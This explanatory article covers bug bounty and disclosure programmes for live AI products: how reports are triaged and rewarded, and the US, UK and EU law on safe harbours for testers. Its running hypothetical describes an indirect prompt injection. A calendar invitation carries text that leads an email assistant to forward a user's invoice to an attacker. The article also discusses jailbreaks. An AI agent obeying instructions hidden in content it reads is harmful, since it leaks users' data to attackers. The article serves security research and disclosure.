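# Bug bounty testing of live AI products

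## How a bug bounty on a live AI product works

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders who find flaws in its systems and report them under published rules. Software companies have long used bounties to learn of security holes before criminals exploit them. AI companies, including Google, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), now run them too. Participants attack a chatbot, an AI browser or a coding assistant, often the same one the public uses, and tell the company what went wrong.

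A disclosure programme, like a bug bounty, gives outsiders a channel for reporting flaws, but the company does not promise payment. In both types of programme, the company publishes a scope, which lists the systems that outsiders may test and the flaws that qualify. It usually adds a legal safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith research that meets its conditions. Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and correct flaws and is designed to avoid harm.

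### What testers look for

"Flaw" is the broadest term for what a tester might report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a condition or behaviour that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on the safety or security of an AI system, or on other unwanted effects of its use. A flaw need not have caused harm yet, and an event that has caused harm is called an incident. Security specialists prefer the word "vulnerability", and often mean a defect in the software around the model, such as a missing check that lets one customer open another's files. AI products have these defects, as other websites do, but they also have weaknesses that come from the model itself, which takes instructions in plain language and cannot reliably distinguish authorised instructions from unauthorised ones.

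A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks work for only one question. In Anthropic's August 2024 announcement *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, a jailbreak counts as universal if it gets the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions, which is a practical way to test whether one technique works across many topics.

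Prompt injection is text that a model wrongly takes for an instruction it should follow. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the system, and indirect when the attacker hides it in a web page, an email or a document that the system will read later. Direct injection is not clearly distinct from jailbreaking. Indirect injection harms the user, who may notice nothing odd. OpenAI (2026) calls indirect injection "third party prompt injection" and describes it as attacker text that hijacks a victim's agent, so that the agent does something harmful or leaks the victim's information.

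An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools such as a browser, email or code. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists the Atlas browser, the coding tool Codex and the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services among the OpenAI products open to testers. Indirect injection is much more dangerous with an agent than with a plain chatbot, because a poisoned page may lead the chatbot to give a misleading answer but can lead an agent with access to a mailbox to send email.

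### One report, from the rules to the repair

A hypothetical company sells an assistant that reads its customers' mail and calendars and can send messages for them. The company offers a bounty for flaws in the assistant through a platform, which is a firm that supplies reporting software, a pool of independent testers and, if the company wants, staff to check the reports. Two such platforms are HackerOne, which works with Anthropic, and Bugcrowd, which works with OpenAI.

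A tester, Ines, starts by reading the programme's page to learn what is in scope and what pays. On a live product, the prohibitions matter at least as much, because the same system holds other people's data. As of July 2024, for example, OpenAI's security bounty required testers to use only their own accounts. Anyone who came across another person's data had to stop, report it at once and delete all copies. Testers also had to keep the flaw confidential until OpenAI allowed them to disclose it, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

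Ines opens two accounts, one as the attacker and one as the victim. Bugcrowd advises its customers to give each tester two accounts, because a tester with only one will miss flaws that let one user access what belongs to another. OpenAI's safety bounty requires any victim account to be the researcher's own test account, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

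From the attacker's account Ines sends the victim's account a calendar invitation. Its description contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant, telling it to forward the latest invoice in the mailbox to an outside address. She then logs in as the victim and asks what the week looks like. The assistant reads the calendar, comes to the invitation and forwards the invoice. (The idea is not far-fetched. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a malicious calendar invitation to illustrate one of the attacks for which Google pays.)

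One success is weak evidence, because a language model can respond differently to the same input on the next try. Ines runs the attack in twenty fresh sessions, and it works in thirteen. That would be reliable enough for OpenAI's safety bounty, which requires an injection of this kind to work at least half the time.

Her report has to let a stranger repeat the attack. She gives the text of the invitation, every step in order, the count of thirteen in twenty, a recording, and a sentence or two on what a real attacker could steal. She also has to say exactly what she attacked. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, the version, the way the tester reached it and the location. "Claude" alone could mean any of several model families and modes, reached through the website, the programming interface or another firm's product. Most reporting forms do not collect these details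 in a standard way, and the one OpenAI uses on Bugcrowd has only seven fields, so the tester needs to know what to include.

The next step is triage, which means checking incoming reports for validity, novelty and severity. In this case an engineer at the platform does the first round. Under Bugcrowd's *Engineered Triage Guide* (2023), the engineer first checks whether the report is in scope and whether somebody has already sent it, then repeats the attack, assigns the flaw to a category and assesses its impact. Here the engineer's first attempt fails because the assistant on the test account has no permission to send mail. The report goes into a waiting state until Ines explains the setting. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a report on that platform that waits more than 30 days for such an answer closes automatically, without harm to the tester's standing.

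Standing matters because HackerOne keeps a reputation score for each tester. Testers gain seven points for a flaw that the company resolves, lose five for a report with no valid, reproducible issue, and lose ten for spam. If another tester had reported the same invitation trick a week earlier, Ines's report would have been closed as a duplicate. The company may also have already known about the flaw. Bugcrowd therefore urges companies to upload their known issues before a programme opens, so that Bugcrowd's engineers can recognise repeats and testers have some reason to believe them when they say a flaw was already known. A company that skips this step should expect to pay for every valid report, including reports of flaws it already knew about.

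After the platform has validated a report, the company reviews it and does not have to accept the platform's verdict. *HackerOne Process*, an internal handbook from the software company GitLab, tells staff to "trust but verify" the platform's validation before they calculate their own severity score. Some AI companies do more of this work themselves. OpenAI says that its own safety and security teams triage reports to its safety bounty and may move reports between the safety and security bounties.

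The reward depends on the severity of the flaw. Bugcrowd uses a public catalogue of known types to grade flaws from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational), and each grade has a range of rewards. The catalogue's grade is only a starting point. CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity agency, uses the same catalogue on the disclosure platform it runs for government agencies, and warns them that a flaw's base priority is not the same as its accepted impact. There is plenty of room to argue about the severity of flaws in AI products. The sample table in HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*, a guide for customers, rates disclosure of another user's sensitive information as medium, worth $1,500, and a prompt injection that makes an assistant change settings on another user's behalf as high, worth $5,000. Ines's attack resembles both, because it leaks one invoice by making the assistant act for someone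 else. The company settles on high.

The company pays when it accepts the report, before the flaw is fixed. On Bugcrowd, the company normally confirms the flaw and marks it as unresolved, and the software then prompts the company for a reward. Bugcrowd asks companies to make this decision within five days of triage, and says that long delays are associated with fewer testers and fewer reports later on.

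Only the company is responsible for repairing the flaw, though the tester may check the result. HackerOne has a retesting state for this, and the report can return to an open state if the attack still works. In the invented case, the engineers make the assistant ask for confirmation before it sends anything to a new address, which closes the route whatever the model reads. They could instead have trained the model to ignore instructions in calendar entries, but a differently worded invitation might still get through, and it would be much harder to tell when the flaw was gone. The final state, "resolved", comes from ordinary software and fits some AI flaws better than others. HackerOne tells customers that many AI safety flaws need something broader than a code fix, such as retraining.

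### Live products, copies and simulations

Ines attacked a product in real use, but many programmes called bug bounties give testers a different kind of target. In the strict sense, a live target is a product with real users or real connected services that testers have permission to attack. The number of people with permission doesn't affect whether a target is live.

OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, is open to the public and covers ChatGPT Agent and other products that customers use every day. An injection that works there works against the same filters, permissions and account controls that protect customers from real attackers.

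A bug bounty on a live product may also be limited to invited testers. For its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI chose people with suitable experience and bound them to secrecy. It offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five questions on biological safety, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. The only permitted target was the model inside Codex Desktop, a live coding application that OpenAI's ordinary customers also had on their machines. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into a continuing private programme, doubled the reward and named GPT-5.6 as the next model in scope.

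Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, invited testers get free access to a "model alias", a test copy of a deployed model that reflects the newest model and its classifiers (filters that screen for forbidden content). Anthropic describes the aim as finding universal jailbreaks in its deployed systems. A jailbreak that works on the copy very probably works on the original, but that inference holds only as far as the two match. A copy set aside for authorised attacks has no ordinary customers and is not connected to their mailboxes or files. The copy can also include safeguards that the product does not yet have. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes a test of unreleased classifiers that the company had fitted to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the purpose.

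In a simulated environment, the surroundings are artificial as well. The organiser might invent a company and its staff, fill their mailboxes with made-up messages and plant a secret for testers to extract. Prize contests often take this form, and the platforms sell a similar service. In HackerOne's red-teaming service, selected researchers attack a customer's AI system for 15 or 30 days. HackerOne recommends using a dedicated sandbox (an isolated test system) and changing it as little as possible during testing. It also suggests fixed payments for "flags", which are agreed bad outcomes that testers try to bring about. One example is $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood. A flag captured in a sandbox shows that the model can fail in that way without exposing any customers. Whether the same failure would expose customers of the real service depends on parts of that service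 that the sandbox may lack.

The platforms steer companies away from live targets for sensible reasons. Bugcrowd recommends testing a pre-production copy where possible, because it usually holds no customer data and breaking it doesn't disrupt customers. Testers can also try a new version before the public sees it. But testing a copy shows the company less about how its product behaves when it is connected to real services and other things are changing around it, and those conditions may matter most for an agent.

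### From bias bounties to safety bounties

In 2020, a group of AI researchers recommended that developers try paying bounties for reports of bias and unsafe behaviour, as well as security holes. They argued that outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them, which left the work to journalists, civil society groups and users complaining in public. They thought software bugs were an imperfect model because some AI flaws have no ready fix. A company might sometimes pay for the information alone, so that it could at least warn its users.

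Twitter ran a bounty for algorithmic bias from 30 July to 6 August 2021. Users had complained in October 2020 that the site's picture-cropping algorithm treated people unequally, and Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* recounts that the company's own assessment confirmed this. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter’s decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that anyone could examine the code and submit an analysis of its biases to compete for one of five prizes of $500 to $3,500. Testers were not attacking a live target, because they worked from released code and Twitter had begun to phase out automatic cropping that May. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praised the experiment but pointed out that Twitter had opened a fairly unimportant algorithm, one people could already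 probe by posting pictures from dummy accounts. Twitter did not open the algorithms that arrange the timeline and match users to advertisements.

The large AI companies first offered bounties for security bugs. OpenAI (2023) opened its first program in April 2023, with rewards from $200 to $20,000. Google (2023) extended its existing bounty to AI products in October, and by then Microsoft was offering $2,000 to $15,000 for qualifying bugs, according to TechRepublic's *Google Offers Bug Bounties for Generative AI Security Vulnerabilities*. In its July 2024 rules, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and other faults in what the model wrote, on the ground that these were not discrete bugs that engineers could fix directly, and directed reports of them to an unpaid feedback form. Anthropic, by contrast, paid invited testers for safety problems in its public models, before turning to universal jailbreaks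 in August 2024.

On 25 March 2026 OpenAI opened its public safety bounty, with rewards of up to $7,500. It accepts reports of harmful behaviour by agents even where there is no conventional security hole. Reports must still identify clear steps to fix the problem, and jailbreaks remain outside the public programme.

Security flaws still earn far larger rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reported in November that OpenAI had raised the base reward for critical flaws in its core products to as much as $30,000, with up to $100,000 for exceptional ones before bonuses. The field is also growing quickly, according to HackerOne, a firm that profits from it. Its head, Kara Sprague, told Zorz (2026), in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that the number of programmes with AI systems in scope had doubled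 in two years and that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities had risen by 222%.

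## What the law forbids and what a safe harbour permits

Ines attacked the assistant with the company's permission and used only accounts she owned. If she had sent the same invitation without permission, a prosecutor might have investigated her for a computer crime. The company could have sued her under anti-hacking law, copyright law or its own terms of service, or it could have closed her accounts. A safe harbour protects against some of these threats much better than others. American law matters most because it governs many of the leading AI developers.

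### Authorised access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US law against hacking, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences also cover a person who "exceeds authorised access", which roughly means being allowed to use one part of a computer and entering another part that is off limits. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the Act, and companies can bring civil suits.

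Someone who guesses a password to enter a system fairly clearly lacks authorisation. Authorisation is much less clear for a chatbot that anyone can sign up for and type into. A tester who persuades a model to break its rules has used the same access as any other user, and Ines's calendar invitation arrived through a channel that the company leaves open to strangers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers could still use the Act to sue researchers who access a model in a way the developer did not intend, though it adds that attacks on AI models complicate the legal analysis.

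The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States (2021). A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the phrase covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits to a person, not using permitted parts for an improper purpose.

Federal prosecutors received new instructions in May 2022, and Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* links several of them to that decision. The instructions are in the Department of Justice's *9-48.000*, a section of the manual for its attorneys. Prosecutors may charge someone with exceeding authorised access only if code or configuration, rather than a contract, divides the computer into areas, and only if the person knew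 the facts that put an area out of bounds. Breaking a public website's terms of service is not enough. For example, the Department will not treat setting up a fictional account on a hiring site as a breach of the Act, even if it breaks a contract. It may still charge someone who uses their own account on a shared service to get into another person's. A bounty rule that testers use only their own accounts therefore protects customers and also helps testers avoid conduct that prosecutors may still charge.

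The policy also tells prosecutors to decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing, and meant to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability, and must do so in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or services, or of the people who use them. Someone who looks for flaws in order to extort the owner does not qualify. In announcing the policy, the Department of Justice warned that claiming to do research does not protect people acting in bad faith.

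Under the policy, prosecutors can use a technical barrier as evidence that the defendant knew the access was unauthorised, even if the barrier failed. It is unclear how that would apply to a language model that refuses a request and then complies after the tester rewords it. The refusal is a kind of barrier, but the tester has not entered a file or an account that belongs to someone else, which the policy requires for a charge of exceeding authorised access.

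According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research*, the Justice Department's policy does not affect civil claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so a company that dislikes a researcher's findings can sue whether or not prosecutors bring charges.

### Terms of service

A company can act against a tester under its terms of service, which every user accepts, without relying on an anti-hacking law. Longpre and colleagues reviewed the rules of seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms for popular systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney, prohibited much of what safety researchers do, such as jailbreaking a model or getting round its safety guardrails. The companies had written these terms to deter misuse but made no clear exception for research. Under the terms, a company could close a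 researcher's account without appeal or justification, or take legal action.

Some companies have made the legal threat explicit. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, told users who knowingly infringed other people's intellectual property at its expense that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". OpenAI, in asking a court to dismiss the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, alleged that the newspaper's probing of ChatGPT amounted to hacking. The *Times* is a large company with lawyers, but a doctoral student who had run similar prompts would have had reason to worry.

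### The ban on bypassing technical protections

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. Software is also copyrighted, so a researcher who defeats a lock on a program to study it may break the law even without copying anything for sale. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, and security research already has one.

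In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, and a group of academic researchers then asked the Office to widen it to research on "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement and harmful outputs generally. Their opponents included the licensing bodies for disc encryption, which feared that a broad exemption might cover Blu-ray players.

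The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains why, and the reasoning is much more favourable to testers than the result. The Register accepted that the copying involved in the research was probably lawful. She objected that section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way, and she examined the three obstacles they had described.

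The Register first considered researchers who said that after a ban they might open a new account with a different credit card and telephone number, or borrow a colleague's account. She agreed that a login system is a classic access control, but most of the district courts that had considered the point had held that entering valid credentials, even without permission, is not circumvention. She took the same view of these researchers, but would have taken a different one if they had planned to hack the login system itself.

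Researchers also ran into rate limits, which stop a user from sending too many requests in a short time. Some made their software wait a little longer after each error message. The Register of Copyrights thought this looked more like complying with the limits than evading them, and noted that OpenAI's own documentation explained how to do it. Others switched between internet addresses. On the little evidence she had, this did not seem to bypass an effective access control either.

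The guardrails are the most important of the three for AI testing. A company may filter what goes into a model and what comes out, add hidden instructions to the user's text, or train the model to refuse. The Register found that none of these controls access to a work as the statute defines it, because an almost infinite variety of prompts will pass through them without a password or other key. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other. It may defeat the guardrail's purpose, but it does not remove or disable the technology itself. If the company then closes the account, it is enforcing its terms of service.

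The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, which presents the Hacking Policy Council's side, treats this reasoning as good news. Researchers threatened under section 1201 for using a jailbreak prompt can now quote the Copyright Office in reply. This protects them less than an exemption would, because the Register repeatedly tied her findings to a thin record, and a court that heard better evidence could reach another conclusion. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, had already done so. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), it agreed that section 1201 would not reach most of the activities, but it thought that certain prompts might count as circumvention and supported an exemption. Researchers who break encryption for a purpose other than security probably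 remain exposed to claims under section 1201.

Suzy Wilson, a Copyright Office official, said the refusal to grant the exemption was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register of Copyrights called the research important and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

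According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, the Office published its proposals for the next round of exemptions on 28 October 2026. It sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, with the first comments due on 7 December. The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents contested. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

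### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The British equivalent of the US anti-hacking law is the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The Act makes it an offence to use a computer with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Consent from somebody entitled to control the access makes it authorised, and a bounty's published rules give that consent for the systems they list. A tester who goes outside those systems is in a weak position, because the Act as passed had no defence for people who meant well but lacked consent. British security firms have campaigned for years to add one.

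Each European Union member state writes its own computer crime laws, but a 2013 directive requires all of them to punish intentional access to an information system "without right" where the person gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. Access is not "without right" if the owner authorises it or national law permits it. The preamble to NIS2, a later cybersecurity directive, encourages states to issue guidelines against prosecuting information security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but does not require either. A tester in one country who attacks a service in another may have to comply with both countries' laws.

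On both sides of the Atlantic, then, whether testing is legal depends mostly on the owner's permission. The allowances lawmakers and prosecutors have made for people without permission are mostly meant for security researchers, and much AI testing is not security research.

### Why a bias test may not count

Suppose a tester sends a hiring assistant 500 pairs of applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and finds that it ranks one group lower. The tester has acted in good faith and harmed nobody. But the Justice Department's definition covers only people looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a biased ranking is hard to describe as either. The definition mentions safety only in the part about how the person uses the findings, and a researcher has to satisfy both parts.

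The same problem arises with tests for sexual images of real people, toxic language, false statements and copied text. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy observes that companies' disclosure policies have generally had the same limit as the legal protections, because their drafters were thinking of stolen data and broken logins. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) criticize the same gap in public policy. They write that Congress encourages companies to offer bounties and protection for security research but has not yet done the same for AI safety research.

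HackerOne asked the Justice Department to explain how its policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in January 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). In May 2026 the manual's section on the Act was still dated May 2022.

The gap probably matters less in criminal law than the complaints suggest. The tester with the 500 pairs typed ordinary text into their own account. Under the Department's policy that is not unauthorised access, whatever the terms of service say, so the tester does not need the exception for good-faith research. The gap matters more for someone studying bias whose method also involves access they have no right to. It matters a great deal in dealings with the company, which can sue for breach of contract or close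 the account even over a harmless test. Much of the effort to protect AI testers has therefore gone into getting promises from companies.

### HackerOne's two statements

HackerOne offers its customers two ready-made safe harbour statements. The first, the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, dates from 2022 and covers security research on websites, programming interfaces and other conventional software. HackerOne (2026) announced the second, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on 20 January. It covers work that the Gold Standard may miss, such as probing how a model behaves, producing unintended outputs and getting past safety measures. A company can adopt either statement or both. New programmes get the Gold Standard unless they opt out, but companies must opt in to the AI statement.

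A company that adopts the AI statement recognises good-faith AI research as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over it. It also grants limited exemptions from terms of service that would otherwise forbid the work, and agrees to support the researcher if a third party brings a claim. The exemptions are the most useful part for someone testing for bias or harmful outputs, because that person's greatest legal risk is breaching the terms of service.

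For security research, HackerOne uses the Justice Department's definition of good faith almost word for word. Under its provisions, a company should not decide by itself that a researcher has acted in bad faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common practice in security research. By contrast, Longpre and colleagues found that in early 2024 Anthropic and Meta both had safe harbours that gave the company "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so either company could end the protection if it was unhappy with the research.

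HackerOne's guidance, however, does not name anyone to settle disputes. If a company and a tester disagree about whether the tester, who forwarded twenty invoices, should have stopped at one, and each can point to a practice that supports its view, only a court can settle the matter, though the tester would have a much better text to argue from than before.

Once the safe harbour applies to a piece of research, a company also cannot withdraw it because of a later dispute, such as one over publication. HackerOne makes an exception for clear evidence of bad faith, on the grounds that the safe harbour never applied in such a case. This is logical, but a company that wants to escape its promise could claim that the researcher acted in bad faith, which is another reason why it matters who decides whether the safe harbour applies.

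Adopting a safe harbour statement does not change a programme's scope. If a company lists its assistant but not its billing system, the billing system remains out of scope. A company may also promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still pay nothing for it.

HackerOne also tells companies that the statement can benefit them. Under some privacy laws, it is unclear whether a tester seeing customer data counts as a breach that the company must report. A clear statement that the tester was authorised may help the company argue that it does not. This is a legitimate reason to adopt the statement, but it is separate from protecting researchers, and HackerOne sells the service to companies.

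HackerOne's announcement does not name any AI companies that have adopted the second statement. It lists Anthropic among the "industry leaders" that use HackerOne, which means only that Anthropic is a customer. A company that has adopted the statement displays a badge on its programme page, so testers can check before they start. The large developers have tended to write their own rules. CyberScoop reported in January that Anthropic's disclosure policy defined good faith as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and expected researchers to do no more than they needed to prove it. OpenAI picked the members of its red-teaming network, outsiders whom it commissions to attack its systems, through an application process. Neither company answered the outlet's request for comment. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that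 no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation.

### A promise about lawsuits and a promise about accounts

In a March 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues ask AI developers to make two commitments. Many of the 23 authors had tested AI systems themselves. HackerOne lists a version of the proposal among the recommendations behind its AI statement.

In the paper's draft of a legal safe harbour, the familiar kind, the company promises not to bring or threaten legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, gives up any claim under section 1201 and waives its terms of service as far as the research requires. The draft extends beyond security to any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including bias and hate speech. The company must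 not be the sole judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith.

The technical safe harbour is newer and harder to keep. The company promises to make all reasonable efforts not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. It also agrees to explain its decisions, offer an appeal to anyone it suspends and restore the account if the research proves legitimate. The paper argues for this protection because a suspension can stop research before any lawsuit arises. It reports suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, but withholds most of the details to protect the researchers. In one public case, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, a co-author of the paper, without warning after he tested whether it reproduced copyrighted film images. He opened new accounts and lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions, and the company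 also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

The evidence for a wider chilling effect is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, and the paper acknowledges that this sample leaves out everyone the rules had already deterred. People in those conversations described colleagues who waited for others to go first, or who chose mild tests over offensive ones. In a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some feared testing a company would hurt their chances of getting a job there. These accounts are plausible, but they don't show how much research the rules have prevented.

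Companies worry that if they make both promises, people who want instructions for a weapon will claim to be researchers. Drawing on an earlier proposal for research on social media, the paper argues that protection should depend on what a person did, not on who they claim to be. Researchers are protected only if they follow the rules on privacy, harm and disclosure and can show afterwards that they did. Somebody who extracts dangerous instructions and uses or sells them has broken the rules, so the company can still sue. The company also remains free to block harmful requests from everyone.

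This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a court looks at conduct after the event and terms of service will deter few people who want to build a weapon. It works less well for account suspensions. A company suspends an account to stop something that may be happening at that moment, so it has to decide before anyone knows the outcome. If it wrongly leaves a malicious user alone, it can't take back the instructions its model has already given out.

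To address this difficulty, the paper proposes that researchers register in advance, giving their names, institution, account key, topic and timetable. When the company's filters flagged an account, staff would look for a registration and could suspend the account if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, whether the forbidden requests matched the stated topic and whether the researcher had followed the disclosure rules. A researcher who still lost the account could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who would answer within about 30 days. Alternatively, universities and non-profit bodies could vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse under their keys.

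This would probably keep out most impostors, but also many bounty hunters. Ines has no university to vouch for her. She works alone, under a username, and she chose her target on the morning she attacked it. A scheme that relies on institutions suits a planned academic study of bias far better than it suits the people bounty platforms recruit. For them, a bounty's own arrangements, such as test accounts the company issues to invited testers, may be the more practical technical safe harbour. The authors acknowledge that the objections to their proposal need more attention and that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though the authors thought its boundaries unclear.

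In refusing the exemption from section 1201, the Register quoted the paper's remark that legal safe harbours "do not prevent account suspensions". She reasoned that if suspensions would hold back research anyway, copyright law was not the cause of the problem. This use of the paper's argument about accounts was almost certainly unintended.

### Where the promise runs out

People often find flaws by accident. A customer might notice that the assistant has forwarded a file after reading an odd invitation, repeat the trick twice to be sure, and only then discover that the company has a bounty. Some companies protect people only once they accept the company's terms, often when they submit a report, which leaves it unclear whether earlier testing is covered. HackerOne advises against this and recommends that protection apply by default to all good-faith research that is properly reported, including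 testing done before the report. Under such a policy, the customer would be protected from action by the company if the three attempts were made in good faith, and they would very likely meet that standard if they involved only the customer's own account.

The timing of the company's statement also matters, because the Justice Department's policy concerns whether the person had authorisation when they acted. If the company had already published a general authorisation, it can say that this covered the customer, even though the customer hadn't read it. Publishing one afterwards would let the company promise not to sue, but would not make the earlier access authorised. Neither of HackerOne's statements would cover the customer's access to a system outside the programme's scope.

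Third parties are harder to deal with because an AI agent is useful largely for its connections to other firms' services. Suppose the mailbox in Ines's test belongs to a separate email provider. The assistant's maker can authorise an attack on the assistant, but not on the provider's servers. HackerOne's AI statement therefore applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. The company agrees to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim against them, and in the draft by Longpre and colleagues it would "take steps to make known" that the researcher acted in good faith. That would help, but it would not oblige the provider to drop its claim, and neither text commits the company to paying the researcher's legal costs or damages.

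The same problem can run the other way. Many firms build products on a model that they rent from a developer. HackerOne told the Copyright Office that the owner of a model might run a bounty while the firm that had deployed the model did not. The developer's permission would then cover the model but not the product in which the tester found it. Ines should therefore find out who runs each part of what she is testing, which an outsider can't always tell. (If the test damages another firm's service, she has a different and larger problem.)

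Account suspension shows most clearly that the various protections are largely independent of one another. If an automatic filter closes Ines's account halfway through her twenty sessions, the company has still kept its promise not to sue, and she has little to complain of unless it has also given a technical safe harbour. The Register of Copyrights thought that opening another account to finish the testing would not breach section 1201, but added in a footnote that this was not an endorsement. Doing so might well breach the terms of service. Under the Justice Department's policy, breaching a term does not automatically cancel a person's authorisation, but an express withdrawal does, such as a clear letter telling the person to stop. The Department considers any access after that unauthorised.

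An automated suspension notice falls somewhere between those two. The user receives it in writing, but it may not make clear whether the company has banned the person or only disabled one login. A careful tester would stop, write to the people who run the bounty and wait for an answer, even though that could take longer than the test. A company could spare testers this trouble by stating in its rules what a suspension means and whom to ask.

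A company can't bind a prosecutor, but its permission carries considerable weight in a criminal case because the crime is access without authorisation, and the company can usually give that authorisation. The Department will not charge a person with unauthorised access if somebody with the necessary authority had allowed it. Copyright law works similarly. Breaching section 1201 wilfully and for private financial gain can be a crime, and a bounty is a financial gain. But circumvention means acting without the copyright owner's authority, and a tester who stays within the scope of the owner's programme has that authority.

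A tester who goes outside the scope depends on the Department's restraint. Its policy gives defendants no right they can enforce in court. Prosecutors must consult the Department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they intend to go against the specialists' advice, but the Department can change these internal checks. The policy does not govern prosecutors in other countries or in the individual states, many of which have their own anti-hacking laws.

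Some testing is illegal even if the company permits it. In certain places it is a crime to knowingly get a model to produce some kinds of content, particularly images and video, and there is no general exception for testers. A company may want to know whether its image generator will make sexual pictures of children, but its bounty can't authorise members of the public to find out by making them. Longpre and colleagues ask governments to issue clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, a safe harbour. They suspect that only a statute could guarantee that protection.

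## Which AI flaws qualify for payment

The company paid Ines because she used a calendar invitation to take an invoice from another person's mailbox. Most public bounties would have paid her nothing for persuading the assistant to explain how to build a bomb, even though many people would consider that a worse failure. This is because of how companies define a flaw.

### Two definitions of a flaw

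Under the older definition, a flaw is a breach of a security goal, whatever caused it. Security engineers usually name three goals: confidentiality (only people entitled to data can see it), integrity (nobody changes data or systems without authority) and availability (the service keeps running). OpenAI uses this definition in its policy on CVE numbers, the identifiers for known vulnerabilities in a public catalogue. The policy does not cover jailbreaks or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

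Under the newer definition, a flaw is any failure peculiar to a model. Such failures arise because the model learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The two definitions sort the same reports differently:

| What the tester reports | Breach of a security goal? | Failure peculiar to a model? |
|---|---|---|
| A missing check on a chatbot's website lets one customer open another's files | Yes | No |
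| A calendar invitation makes an assistant forward an invoice | Yes | Yes |
| Someone copies a secret model by studying its answers | Yes | Yes |
| A user gets a model to write bomb-making instructions | No | Yes |
| A model invents a court case | No | Yes |
| A hiring assistant ranks one group of names lower | No | Yes |

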